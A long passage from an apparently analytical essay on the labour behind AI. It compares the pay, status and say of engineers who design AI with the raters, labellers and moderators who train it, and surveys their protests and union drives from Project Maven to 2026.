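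Secrecy was strict even for these professionals. Dzieza found that managers referred to each customer only as "the client", and that workers who discovered its identity could not tell their own colleagues. Some were so afraid of breaking the rules that they made up substitutes for projects' existing code names. In an online forum, for example, workers called a project code-named "Raven" "Poe" instead.

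These cases weaken the link between training AI and low status, but they support the argument that trainers lack influence. A lawyer with an excellent education and a high hourly rate may still have no say over the project. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) similarly describes trainers on $150 an hour as expendable.

The experts also complicate the definition, because their work closely resembles design. When a software engineer writes a test for a model's code, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan would presumably call the engineer a designer. Like that test, Katya's criteria for a chatbot's answers specified what the finished system should do.

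Some Mercor projects ask professionals to create a fictional company in which an AI model can practise. Teams of lawyers, consultants or bankers receive their own email accounts and calendars, and produce a hundred or more documents about an imaginary business decision, in one case whether a mining company should build data centres. Another team then writes tasks that the model is likely to fail, along with the ideal answers. An engineer who programmed the company's fake email system would be a designer and the consultant who wrote the emails would be a trainer, although the model needs both the system and the emails to practise.

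The engineer often decides how the laboratory uses these materials, while the consultant only delivers them. That difference in authority doesn't show that the consultant's task involves less design, and Amrute could accept it without changing her argument.

### When designers become trainers

Under Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's definition, an engineer can be both a designer and a trainer. Data buyers in China already pay for records of people completing whole tasks, and a laboratory could record its own staff in the same way. Suppose it captures everything its programmers type, including their mistakes and corrections, and trains a coding model on the result. The programmers would meet the definition's data clause because they feed data into an AI system under an employment contract. They would still be designers because they also construct AI systems.

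The programmers would keep their salaries while supplying this data, know whose model they were training and perhaps own shares in the company that benefits. Training an AI system therefore doesn't have to mean low pay. The programmers might still share other trainers' worry that their work will help AI replace people. In the American survey, 36 per cent of data workers believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs, and 52 per cent believed they were training it to replace other people's.

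Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer, is in a similar position. She works on Google projects but is employed by Accenture, a consulting company. She told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that writers on her team have to use AI tools, fix their errors, and train them to work as well as people. She estimated that the writers spent a quarter of the day answering the client's complaints about quality. Some writers had been reassured that the tool wouldn't replace them because it couldn't check all 400 of the team's style rules, but the rules were cut to about 200 in response.

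Kirk took a writing job, and training a model became part of it. The same could happen in any occupation whose output a model can learn to copy, so the number of trainers may grow without anyone being hired as one. Dzieza reports that some creative professionals already see the work as training their own replacements. An Emmy-winning documentary director told a screenwriter at Mercor that it was like being handed a shovel to dig one's own grave.

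### When AI does both jobs

AI systems now write most of the code at the leading laboratories. They also compare answers and generate examples for other models, which used to be trainers' work. The systems are not AI workers, because nobody employs them or signs a contract with them, but they change the work of the people around them.

An engineer who once wrote a program line by line may now describe what it should do, let a model write it and check the result. That brings the job closer to Katya's, although the engineer can usually put the program into use and she could not. Such engineers still count as designers because Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's definition uses the verbs "design" and "apply", but many would not if it required them to write code.

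Trainers also use AI, but with less freedom. A retail expert at Mercor had to write requests that a model would fail. After the time allowed for each task fell from eight hours to three and a half, she turned off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change a request so that they couldn't answer it. She then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded AI-written. All the data companies that Dzieza covered prohibit using chatbots in this way.

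They have a commercial reason for the rule. A laboratory that buys an expert's judgement does not want to pay for the output of a model it could have run itself. Training a model on AI-generated material can also make it worse, although developers use synthetic data successfully for some purposes. An engineer who gets a model to write a program has still delivered a program, but an expert who gets a model to write an opinion has not delivered the judgement the laboratory paid for.

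This difference between the two kinds of work doesn't depend on anyone's contract, but clients and suppliers do not always respect it. Andrew Lauzon, a senior rater at GlobalLogic, said that managers told raters to ask Gemini, Google's model, when they didn't know something, because independent research took too long. If raters followed that instruction, some of the opinions Google paid them for to help improve Gemini came from Gemini itself.

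### Task, contract or country?

Exposure to disturbing material comes from the task, so Asia would have seen the same videos if she had been a salaried employee. Whether a worker can refuse such material, or get help afterwards, depends on the employer. In the American survey, 62 per cent of workers had no mental health support from their employer, and 11 per cent said they would lose their job if they didn't sign a consent form for sensitive content.

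Data workers have unpaid time mostly because of their contracts. Programmers also have slow days and training courses, but their salaries cover them. Of the American data workers, 31 per cent had been suspended, most of them without pay. One former worker for Outlier, an AI training platform, was suspended for three months with no formal way to appeal. A manager eventually restored the account, and the worker concluded that an automated system had flagged it for no good reason.

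Secrecy comes partly from the task, since an unreleased model is a commercial secret for everyone who works on it. But a contractor at Mercor, unlike an engineer at OpenAI, may not know whose model it is, because the laboratory has bought the work through an intermediary.

If the terms of employment matter more than the task, designers on poor terms should have some of the same problems as trainers. The Indian programmers Amrute studied during fieldwork in Berlin were on short-term contracts and visas, and they resented being treated as replaceable "grunt" labour, a category their employers associated with race. Their European and American managers valued them for their knowledge of the Indian market, but also used their background to justify treating them differently from permanent staff. These programmers were not building AI, and the research predates the current boom, but it still shows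 that writing code doesn't guarantee high status, even in an office where other programmers have it.

Whether a worker is an employee or a contractor is therefore a better guide to holidays, sick pay and unpaid training than whether they are a designer or a trainer. It is a poor guide to hourly pay, and being employees did not protect the 200 people who lost their jobs at Scale AI. A better guide to job security is whether a person works directly for the company that develops the AI or for a supplier that the company can replace. Kirk and Gill do very different work, but both depend on a contract between Google and another party. Pay seems to depend more on how scarce a person's skill is and which country they live in than on any of these divisions.

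Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's division remains useful for describing what a person can do about a fault. An engineer on a three-month contract who finds that a model rewards rude answers may be able to change the training program the same day. A rater with a permanent job can give the next rude answer a low score, but may never learn whether anyone fixed the problem.

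## On what grounds do designers and trainers claim a say over AI?

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan describe how a workplace that produces AI handles reports of harm and what reasons workers give for demanding a say in the decision. Workers may argue that the system harms them, that their work made it, or that they see things in it that managers miss.

The authors distinguish harm from malfunction. A face-matching program that works as its engineers intended may still be harmful if the police use it to identify protesters. Two people can disagree about whether it is harmful even if they agree on every technical fact. Because no test can settle that disagreement, it matters who decides.

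### How a workplace handles a complaint

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan divide the process of dealing with a harm into identification, a governance decision and a response. Workers usually identify a harm during their ordinary work, while ethicists do so through audits and research. Journalists sometimes notice it first. Managers could too, but Nedzhvetskaya and Tan found no example in their records.

Managers control the governance decision. They ask whether the institution already has rules for this kind of harm, and they may consult its ethicists. If a profitable product causes the harm, they have a financial reason to deny it, unless they expect a scandal to cost more. Ten of the 25 protests in the study were about specific corporate contracts.

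How workers respond to a problem with an AI system depends on how far the people involved agree about it. Suppose moderators notice that a filter keeps deleting harmless posts in a regional dialect. If managers and ethicists agree that this is unfair, the moderators can relabel the posts and engineers can retrain the filter. If managers decide that the error rate is tolerable, the workers can accept the decision, go to the press or act together. Even an agreed remedy can cause a dispute if some people think it doesn't go far enough.

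Designers and trainers thus work at the beginning and end of the process, but neither group controls the decision in the middle. How they first describe a harm can affect that decision. If someone records the deleted posts as an accuracy problem, an engineer may check only the average error rate, which could be low because few users write in the dialect.

This model is based on public protests, so it is most informative about complaints that managers rejected. If a manager quietly agreed to fix the filter, the case would not appear in the data.

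### Three reasons to be heard

The subjection claim is that workers should be heard because the system harms them. In November 2019, shoppers for the grocery app Instacart published an open letter and walked out, accusing the company of using algorithms to cut their pay. Designers can also make this claim. In June 2020, about 250 Microsoft employees asked the company to end its contract with the Seattle police and said they had witnessed or suffered police violence at protests. They were objecting to Microsoft's help for the police, who had done the harm.

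The product-of-labour claim is that people who made a system should help decide how it is used. In 2018, Microsoft employees asked the company not to bid for JEDI, a cloud computing contract with the American military. In an open letter, they urged technology workers to ask "how your work will be used, where it will be applied", but they didn't say that the contract would hurt them personally.

The proximate-knowledge claim is that workers close to a system understand it better than the people in charge. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's main example predates modern AI. In 1986, 14 employees of the telephone company AT&T and 30 outside computer scientists wrote to President Reagan about "Star Wars", a planned defence against ballistic missiles. They argued from their experience of writing software that the system's code would inevitably contain errors and that nobody could test it fully.

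### Who makes which claim?

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan compiled an archive of more than 300 collective actions in the technology industry between 2010 and 2020. They searched a news database for words such as "strike" or "petition" near words such as "employee", and added tips from organisers, reporters and the public. To be included, an action had to involve at least two workers and a cause that mattered to people outside the company. Twenty-five of the actions mention or involve AI.

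The chapter lists the type of worker and the claims for each of the 25, but does not add up the claims by type of worker. Counting the rows gives this result:

| Claim | Trainers alone (5 actions) | Trainers with designers (5 actions) | No trainers (15 actions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjection | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Product of labour | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| Proximate knowledge | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Some actions involved more than one claim. Ethicists took one of the 15 actions in the last column without designers. Trainers made a subjection claim every time they took part, while the other workers made one only in the email about the Seattle police. The pattern is almost reversed for the product-of-labour claim, which trainers joined in making only twice. Both times, they were Mechanical Turk workers collaborating with academics, once on ethical guidelines for researchers who use the platform and once on a better-paid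 alternative to it. The list does not show which partner made which claim.

The difference in subjection claims is too large to be plausibly due to chance. If the 11 subjection claims were distributed at random among the 25 actions, the probability that all ten actions involving trainers would get one is about 1 in 300,000. The absence of product-of-labour claims from trainers acting alone is much weaker evidence of a difference. If such trainers usually made the claim in 30 per cent of their actions, a sample of five would still contain none about one time in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). The proximate-knowledge claim is only slightly more common among trainers, appearing in four of the ten actions that involve them and four of the other 15.

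These calculations wrongly treat the actions as independent. Seven took place at Google, and four of the ten involving trainers concerned Mechanical Turk. The selection is also uneven. The authors searched only in English, and seven American companies account for 58 per cent of the full archive. The 45 strikes by Chinese food couriers in 2019 appear in the list as a single action. If they were listed separately, actions involving trainers would outnumber the rest by 54 to 15.

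The count also depends on how the list classifies claims. In late 2020, Facebook workers signed two petitions on behalf of content moderators who had to return to the office during the pandemic. The list counts both as subjection claims, although the danger came from a virus rather than an AI system. Judging by the list's descriptions, only three of the ten actions involving trainers were about what software did to workers: Instacart's pay cuts, Uber's dismissals and the Chinese platforms' distance calculations. The other seven concerned pay, working conditions or the people who commission tasks. The count is therefore good evidence that trainers protest about their own treatment, but weaker evidence that they protest about AI.

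*Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern in the same archive after it had grown to 500 entries. Of the entries tagged "white collar", 49.8 per cent also had an "ethics" tag, compared with 8.6 per cent of those tagged "blue collar". These tags don't match the division between designers and trainers exactly, and the larger archive has the same bias towards news in English.

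Trainers may care just as much as designers about how companies use AI. In *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence*, Williams, Miceli and Gebru point out that companies tolerate more dissent from highly paid staff because they hesitate to lose people who can easily find work with a competitor. A labeller who can risk only one dispute with an employer may sensibly choose the one about pay.

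### Does being harmed justify a say over the system?

A worker harmed by a system may deserve relief without deserving any power over the system. A moderator who has nightmares can ask for counselling, shorter shifts and more money, none of which requires a say over which posts the filter deletes. For a driver, relief and power are harder to separate, because a say over pay and jobs has to include a say over the software that sets them, though not necessarily over everything else the software does. An Instacart shopper could reasonably demand a say over how the app calculates pay, but would need another argument for a say over the advertisements that customers see.

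Political theorists have a similar debate about who should take part in a collective decision. The all-affected principle gives influence to everyone the decision affects. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, note that many people attribute its modern form to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle available but saw troubling implications. For example, a friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should be able to vote in American elections. The rival all-subjected principle includes only people who have to obey the decision.

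Nedzhvetskaya and Tan use "subjection" to mean suffering a harm, which is closer to what the theorists call being affected. For the theorists, a person is subjected if someone else has authority over them, even if that authority does them no harm. A driver who works under an app's generous terms is still subjected in this sense.

In *The Demos of the Democratic Firm*, González-Ricoy and Magaña apply both principles to companies. They reject the all-affected principle partly because it would give a say to a company's competitors, since its prices clearly affect them. They borrow an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick in which the person you hope to marry chooses someone else. You are badly affected, but you have no right to a say in the decision.

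González-Ricoy and Magaña also argue that the principle misses what is special about work. Smoke from a waste incinerator may harm its employees and its neighbours equally, but the company also tells the employees what to do all day. It limits the choices of both groups, but it gives only the employees its own goals to pursue. González-Ricoy and Magaña therefore favour the all-subjected principle. They count people who work for Uber or the delivery company Glovo as subjected, however the companies classify them.

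Workers might need a say as well as legal protection, partly because a company can't list every future instruction in an employment contract. It needs to change its instructions when circumstances change, and a law specifying them all in advance would remove much of the reason for having a company. González-Ricoy and Magaña conclude that workers need a share in governing the company, while regulation can often protect its neighbours. The argument suits ride-hailing well. A law can set a minimum rate of pay, but Uber replaced its British pricing system within months, and the next system may cause problems that no legislator has foreseen.

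However, González-Ricoy and Magaña ask who should govern a democratic company, and not everyone agrees that companies should be democratic. The conventional view in corporate law is that shareholders should have control because they own the company. Fung and Gray summarise objections from the political theorist Anna Stilz, who argues that churches, universities and companies can govern themselves legitimately without giving every member an equal vote. She adds that a vote may not protect members of a minority, who can be outvoted every time. A few labellers on a large company's board might benefit less from their votes than from a legal right to sick pay.

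The practical objection that worker representation makes companies inefficient has less support. González-Ricoy and Magaña cite a review which found that having employees on company boards had either no effect on productivity and profitability or a slight, statistically insignificant positive one.

Stehr (2022), in *The Boundary Problem in Workplace Democracy*, prefers the all-affected principle because much of a company's power affects people who don't take its orders. German car makers, for example, have lobbied successfully against stricter European emission rules. He compares gig workers to suppliers who depend on a single large customer, since companies control both without formally employing them. In his view, workers have a strong claim to a say, but so do many other people. Moriarty (2010), in *Participation in the Workplace*, had argued that the case for including some suppliers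 and community members was at least as strong as that for certain employees.

If Stehr is right, both the moderators who train a filter and the people whose posts it deletes have a claim to a say over it. He accepts that companies might compensate people for minor effects, or that governments might regulate where voting is impractical. He also accepts that applying his principle strictly would replace the market with democratic planning, since competitors would have votes too. Many readers will take that as a reason to reject the principle.

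The all-subjected and all-affected principles may be closer than this dispute suggests. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, argue that the all-subjected principle has serious difficulties that theorists might best resolve by treating it as part of the all-affected one. Drivers qualify under either principle, so the disagreement is about who else should have a say. *The Right to AI* (2025) would include citizens in general because AI influences matters such as loans and university admissions. It also bases the right on producing data, which resembles the product-of-labour claim but could cover unpaid users.

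For Fung and Gray, having a say can mean voting, speaking at a council, having a union, or requiring decision-makers to consider the effects on others. The last of these is the weakest, and it would change little for a driver if the company could consider a complaint and then ignore it. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) recommends giving workers and other affected groups influence over AI governance and formal ways to shape decisions, rather than "only occasional consultation".

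Designers often cannot claim a say under the all-affected principle, which, as *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* points out, excludes people as well as including them. A Google engineer in California who helps the military analyse drone footage is unlikely to be a target of the drones, while the people who live beneath them have an obvious claim. The engineer qualifies under the all-subjected principle because they take orders from Google, but they could probably leave for a similar job.

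González-Ricoy and Magaña discuss this problem through an imaginary European who is rich enough to move to another EU country at no cost. Taking away her vote because she could leave still seems wrong. They accept that skilled workers who can easily change jobs are less exposed to abuse. But they would still give these workers a share in governing the company, partly because it makes people more likely to stay and to learn skills specific to that company.

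### Why would paid work leave a claim on the product?

A carpenter who sells a table has no right to decide who sits at it. An engineer's employer has likewise paid for the work and usually owns the result. If payment settles who decides how the work is used, the Microsoft employees had no more right to a say over the military contract than Microsoft's suppliers did.

But an engineer sells something less definite than a table. Stehr contrasts a sale, in which both sides know what they are exchanging, with an employment contract, which lets the employer fill in the details later. He uses the contrast to explain why workers are under a company's authority, but it also helps the product-of-labour claim. Joining Google to improve image search does not mean agreeing to improve the analysis of drone footage, even if the two jobs need the same skills.

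This reply supports a right to refuse more clearly than a right to stop the project. More than 50 IBM engineers asked only for a right to refuse after Donald Trump's election in 2016, when many people feared that his administration would build a register of Muslims. According to Boag and colleagues, the engineers wanted IBM to let employees refuse work on government contracts that violated civil liberties. In 2018, Google employees demanded that the company cancel its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage with AI. Cancellation would also stop willing colleagues from doing the work. An individual's conscience alone can't justify that, so the petitioners needed to show that the project was wrong, or that employees should have a share in such decisions.

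An article on OnLabor, a blog about labour law, argues that resigning, which an employer might suggest to anyone who objects, may not solve the worker's problem. Many technology companies have military or immigration contracts, or products that harm the climate, so an engineer who left one for moral reasons might encounter similar work at the next. Resigning also does nothing about the code the engineer leaves behind.

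One justification for a share in the decision, from the political theorist Laura Valentini, is that people who keep an institution going should help decide how it changes. Fung and Gray describe her argument about the 2016 Brexit referendum, in which she could not vote because she wasn't a British citizen. She thinks she should have had some influence because she contributed to the cooperative arrangements that sustained the country, and not only because the result affected her.

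Applied to a company, this reasoning gives engineers a claim to a say even though they are paid, since taxpayers also receive services in return for their taxes and still vote. It also gives a claim to labellers and to the cooks and cleaners whom Amrute wanted to include. But the claim is to a say in running the company rather than special control over one product, and it is stronger for someone who has worked there for years than for someone who labelled pictures for an afternoon.

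The argument from open-ended contracts also works less well for labellers. A person who agrees to draw boxes around buildings for a few cents has a very specific contract, much like the carpenter's. But unlike the carpenter, who knows the job is to make a table, the labeller doesn't know what the boxes are for.

### What can labellers know if nobody tells them the purpose?

Project Maven depended on labellers as well as engineers. The Intercept (2019) reports that in October 2017 Google sent satellite images to CrowdFlower, the task platform that later became Figure Eight, with instructions for labelling them. People on the platform identified objects so that Google's software could learn to tell them apart. Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, said the labellers did not know they were working for Google or the military. Customers could reveal their identity to workers, but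 most chose not to.

Thousands of Google's employees signed the petition against Maven, and several resigned. Pleskow said in September 2018 that he knew of no discontent among Figure Eight's workers, even after the project had become public. Unhappy workers may not have told him, and many may never have learned that they had worked on Maven. People can't protest against a use of their work that they don't know about, but secrecy was not the only difference between the groups. Google's employees also had better pay and internal message boards on which to organise.

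Secrecy therefore weakens the product-of-labour claim more directly than the claim to special knowledge. A labeller who doesn't know the client may still know that the instructions make no sense for half the pictures, or that people are guessing because the time limit is too short. An engineer who sees only the finished labels could miss both problems. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan argue that no individual fully understands a complex AI system, which makes such partial knowledge more valuable.

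Williams and colleagues describe software that monitored Amazon's delivery drivers for safety violations. Some drivers had to fasten and unfasten a seat belt up to 300 times a day, which put them behind schedule. Adrienne Williams, who was a driver herself, and many other drivers buckled their belts behind their backs, so the system recorded that they were wearing them. Anyone who relied on its data would have concluded that the drivers were safe, but the drivers knew that the delivery targets were making them less safe.

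Knowledge like this is a good reason to listen to workers, but not necessarily to let them decide. A witness to a car crash knows things the judge does not, but the judge still decides the case. Knowing how a system behaves also doesn't settle whether its behaviour is fair. This is a difficulty for Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, who define harms as disputes about values rather than technical failures, because the Star Wars letter was about software errors. The AT&T employees had special authority on whether the program would work, but no comparable authority on whether the United States should want a missile defence.

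The best reply is that workers may keep quiet if nobody has to act on what they report. A driver who buckles the belt behind the seat risks punishment by admitting it, and has little reason to do so if managers won't change the targets. González-Ricoy and Magaña note that workers who participate in running a company are more willing to share information with its managers. Managers may therefore have to give workers a say in order to learn what they know, even if that knowledge alone does not entitle workers to one.

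Dobbe and colleagues propose channels for dissent throughout the development of an AI system, because people with different values may have to redefine what the system is for, and a numerical threshold can't do that. A channel could help a labeller even if the client stayed anonymous, as long as someone with authority over the instructions read the reports. But the company that receives a complaint may also profit from ignoring it. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan therefore want outside arbitrators to set and enforce the terms, and see collective action as the way workers make themselves heard when no arbitrator is available.

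## What have designers and trainers won by acting together?

Designers have occasionally made a company give up a contract or promise not to build something. Trainers have mostly won smaller things, such as a raise or getting a job back, and some lost the work soon afterwards. Few of either group's gains have lasted.

### Project Maven and the promise about weapons

About 4,000 Google employees signed the 2018 petition against Project Maven. They wanted Google to cancel the contract and to state publicly that neither it nor its contractors would ever build technology for war. In April, employees watched executives hold a discussion with some of the people who wrote the petition, but it didn't reassure them. Boag and colleagues report that frustration kept growing, and that the nine engineers who refused to build a security feature for Google's cloud added to the pressure.

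Maven was worth only $9 million, but many people saw it as a trial run for JEDI, the $10 billion military cloud contract. The missing feature was an "air gap", a physical separation between machines that hold government data and all other machines. Without it, Google would have been far behind Amazon and Microsoft in bidding for defence work. The nine engineers therefore had more leverage than such a small group usually would, especially as Google did not want to alienate them by giving the job to someone else.

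In June 2018, Google announced that it would not renew its Maven contract the following year. A week later it published a set of AI principles, which ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people. This was less than the employees had asked for, since Google let the contract run to its end and the principles allowed other military work. Google also withdrew from the bidding for JEDI that October. It said that the work might conflict with its principles, but it also gave a reason unrelated to the protest, that it lacked some of the necessary certifications.

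The promise lasted less than seven years. In February 2025, Google removed the list of uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance, and cited global competition for leadership in AI. The employees had no agreement they could enforce, so Google was free to drop the promise.

Later protests at Google went worse. In April 2024, the company fired about 50 people, by the organisers' count, after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* (2025) argues that companies have adapted to activism, partly by retaliating and partly by signing contracts that don't allow them to withdraw in response to pressure from workers. Under such a contract, workers who petitioned as they did against Maven would be asking managers to break an agreement rather than let it expire.

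Even when a company changes course, its employees may not be the reason. In June 2018, 500 Amazon employees asked the company to stop selling facial recognition to the police. Amazon didn't pause those sales until June 2020, during the mass protests over the murder of George Floyd and a day after IBM had left the market. The employees' letter was one part of the years of research and activism that Boag and colleagues credit with making a pause the safe choice.

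### The protests over Timnit Gebru

About 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,000 people outside the company signed a letter of protest after Gebru lost her job in December 2020. The signatories included many designers as well as ethicists. Her team separately demanded that Google offer Gebru a more senior post and remove a vice-president from the team's chain of command.

The protesters won an apology from the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, for the doubts that Gebru's departure had caused among staff, but Google did not bring her back. In February 2021 they also won changes to some of the company's procedures for handling departures. That month Google put the team under a new leader and fired Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with Gebru.

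### "Pacing the Frontier"

Designers addressed their largest recent letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to the American government instead of an employer. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it had 1,134 signatories at its launch in July 2026, and the total later reached 1,171. The letter warns that automated AI research could advance faster than people can understand or control the results. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories therefore ask the United States to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing such research, but they do not yet ask anyone to slow down.

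The letter's signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. An engineer risks much less by signing the same statement as the boss than by signing a petition against the boss's contract. In Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's terms, workers and managers agreed about a possible harm and sought an outside arbitrator, so the letter is poor evidence that employees can overrule a company.

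Company leaders responded quickly. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed a law that would require outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. The Trump administration was less supportive. Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Trump told foreign leaders the same month that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. The letter had asked for tools, not regulation, so these responses did not quite refuse its request.

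### Mechanical Turk workers and Google's raters

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk have no single employer to petition about their pay, because many clients post tasks there. They started by sharing information through Turkopticon, where workers review clients so that others can avoid those who pay badly or reject good work. On Dynamo, workers planned campaigns and wrote guidelines for academics who post tasks. *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) cites both as tools that help workers coordinate and resist poor conditions. Workers didn't need Amazon's permission to set standards for clients in these ways, but the guidelines were voluntary, and a client could ignore a bad review as long as enough people still accepted the work.

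Google's contracted raters won higher pay after they began organising online in 2022 with the help of the Alphabet Workers Union, which has no right to bargain collectively with Google. In January 2023, raters employed by Appen, an Australian data company, received their first raise. Michigan Public (2023) reports that their pay rose from between $10 and $13 an hour to $14 or $14.50. CODE-CWA's *In Response to Worker Demands*, an account from the union's side, estimates that the raise was worth about $10 million to between 3,000 and 5,000 people, which works out to about $2,000 to $3,300 each.

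The union then held rallies on both American coasts and delivered a petition. In late February it announced a raise that brought pay up to $15 an hour for as many as 5,000 workers, according to Fortune (2023). Some raters who had lost their jobs later got them back. But in its statement on their return, the Alphabet Workers Union said that raters would still earn less than $15 an hour and were still not covered by the minimum standards Google had announced in 2019 for its contract workforce.

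In January 2024, a year after the first raise, Google told Appen that it was ending all contracts between them. Alphabet Workers Union's *Appen Contractors Speak Out Against Contract Cancellation* (2024) estimates that this affected at least 2,000 workers in the United States and Canada. A raise from Appen was worth little to raters once Appen had lost Google as a client. Google may have had commercial reasons to change suppliers, so the timing doesn't prove retaliation.

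At Accenture, another of Google's suppliers, a group of 118 writers, designers and coordinators wanted to form a union. Their work included improving the answers of Google's chatbot. Fortune (2023) reports that in July 2023 more than 70 per cent of them learned that they would lose their jobs. The union accused Google of illegal retaliation.

The evidence of retaliation at GlobalLogic is more detailed. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) describes how Ricardo Levario, a former schoolteacher, and other union members sent 1,800 colleagues a survey about pay and conditions through the company's social channels in January 2025. Two weeks later, GlobalLogic banned the use of those channels during working hours. A manager told raters that they could still chat about films, food and pets, but that money and days off were not really appropriate. Levario sent a complaint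 to GlobalLogic's parent company, Hitachi. The head of human resources replied at 8:59 on Monday morning, and by 1 pm Levario had lost his job.

Union membership tripled. GlobalLogic then fired Michael Bailey, who had recorded his own disciplinary meeting and shared the audio in a private chat for union members. It also fired a third worker, who had warned colleagues that taking on management duties might stop them from joining the union. The raters published a letter in April asking for fairer pay and more job security. More than 200 contractors working on Google's AI lost their jobs that August, according to HR Grapevine (2025). As with Appen, the layoffs may have had other causes, and GlobalLogic was reportedly developing AI that could do the raters' work.

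### Moderators and labellers outside the United States

The Kenyan contractors who classified violent material for OpenAI also moderated content for Meta. Fraizer writes that they lost their jobs when they tried to organise. In *Data Workers Organizing*, Mathenge traces the African Content Moderators Union, formed in 2023, to conditions at Sama, a data company in Nairobi. In April 2025, moderators launched a union alliance across nine countries.

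Moderators in Germany at TikTok and at the outsourcing firms Majorel and Telus have set up works councils, elected bodies that represent employees. Moderators in Spain have held their first strikes. Dachwitz (2026), in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*, reports that organisers elsewhere take both as models. The works councils depend on German law, though, so moderators in Nairobi cannot simply copy them.

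Kenya's Data Labelers Association wants better pay and benefits, better mental health care and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. Koebler reports that in February 2026 it held one of its largest events, at the Nairobi Arboretum, where it signed up members and helped them tell their stories. Such organising is necessary preparation for bargaining because many labellers do not know who else does the work or which company ultimately pays for it.

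A union of African data workers has helped to answer the second question. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), which researchers produced with the union and a non-profit organisation, identifies 17 firms that operate across 43 African countries, mainly for North American and European clients. The workers objected to the conditions of data work, not to the work itself. A union can use the map to find companies to approach, though the map alone doesn't raise pay.

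Data Workers United began with an online meeting of more than 100 people in late November 2026. One participant asked how to organise where no community existed yet, since secrecy clauses often forbid data workers from discussing their jobs. An experienced Venezuelan worker's advice was to start talking to others and collecting information. Over two years, the initiative plans to offer training and support for labour disputes, and it hopes to hold a world congress in autumn 2027.

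One of the two organisations behind the initiative is the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded after leaving Google. The protests over her removal did not get her job back, but her institute now helps trainers organise. A philanthropic organisation in the network of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam funds the initiative. Workers who cannot afford dues may need such funding, but they will also need a plan for when it ends.

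### When the two groups acted together

In the Google Walkout of November 2018, about 20,000 employees protested against the company's handling of sexual harassment. Their demands also covered contractors. Logic, a technology magazine, notes that much of the language came from the labour movement, including the chant that women's rights are workers' rights. Within about a week, Google stopped forcing employees to take harassment claims to private arbitration, but it did not extend this concession to contractors. An organiser interviewed by Sum and colleagues said, a little harshly given that concession, that the walkout won nothing material at first but inspired people at other companies to unionise.

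In 2023, full-time Google employees accompanied raters delivering their petition to a senior vice-president, according to CODE-CWA's *Google Raters Participated in Historic Action at Google HQ*. The petition asked for Google's minimum standards and a meeting to negotiate. The raters got a raise, but the union's later statement shows that they did not get the standards.

The Facebook letters of late 2020 had a similar result. The signatories asked Facebook to let moderators work from home, give them hazard pay and employ them directly. Facebook replied that most of its reviewers were already working from home. It continued to outsource moderation, including to Sama in Nairobi.

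In all three cases, designers supported trainers, but the two groups remained on different contracts. One contractor told Sum and colleagues that they earned "literally a third" of what the person at the opposite desk earned for the same work. Resentment over such gaps makes joint action harder, and a former union organiser asked what solidarity means when people's conditions are so different.

### From protests about ethics to unions

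A failed protest may still make a later one more likely. In *Unlikely Organizers*, Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025) studied professionals such as software engineers and product managers. They distinguish social activism, such as a petition against a military contract, from labour activism over matters such as pay and job security. Using a regression, they found that participation in social activism made labour activism at the same company more likely six months to a year later.

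They argue that professionals want their work to benefit society and protest when it seems not to. Protesting, they say, creates solidarity among participants but also brings them into conflict with managers. Mazo told Bansal (2026), in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push*, that companies had mostly ignored the protesters or retaliated against them, which taught workers that they and their bosses had different goals.

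The order of events supports this account, but it does not rule out others. A company whose managers ignore their staff might have a protest about ethics one year and a union drive the next, even if the protest did not cause the drive. Journalists are also more likely to cover a union drive at a company that is already famous for its protests. This could affect the study's findings because one of its primary sources was Collective Action in Tech's news-based archive, which Nedzhvetskaya and Tan also used. The study covers professionals, so it doesn't show whether labellers follow the same path.

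Staff at Google DeepMind in London who were concerned about military uses of its AI voted to unionise in May 2026, and a ballot covering 1,200 employees was still to come in December. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports that they want a right to refuse some projects on ethical grounds. Managers argue that negotiations can cover only matters such as hours and holiday pay. Steinhorn's publisher, The Worker Agency, also handles press enquiries for the Alphabet Workers Union, so this is a sympathetic account. Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, reports that Google has agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices after a change in the law.

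At Meta, designers have protested against becoming trainers. The company began recording employees' mouse movements and keystrokes to train its AI models, and more than 1,600 workers signed a petition against this. Like many trainers, highly paid engineers were complaining about the data they provided. In June 2026, Meta made a small concession and said that workers could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time.

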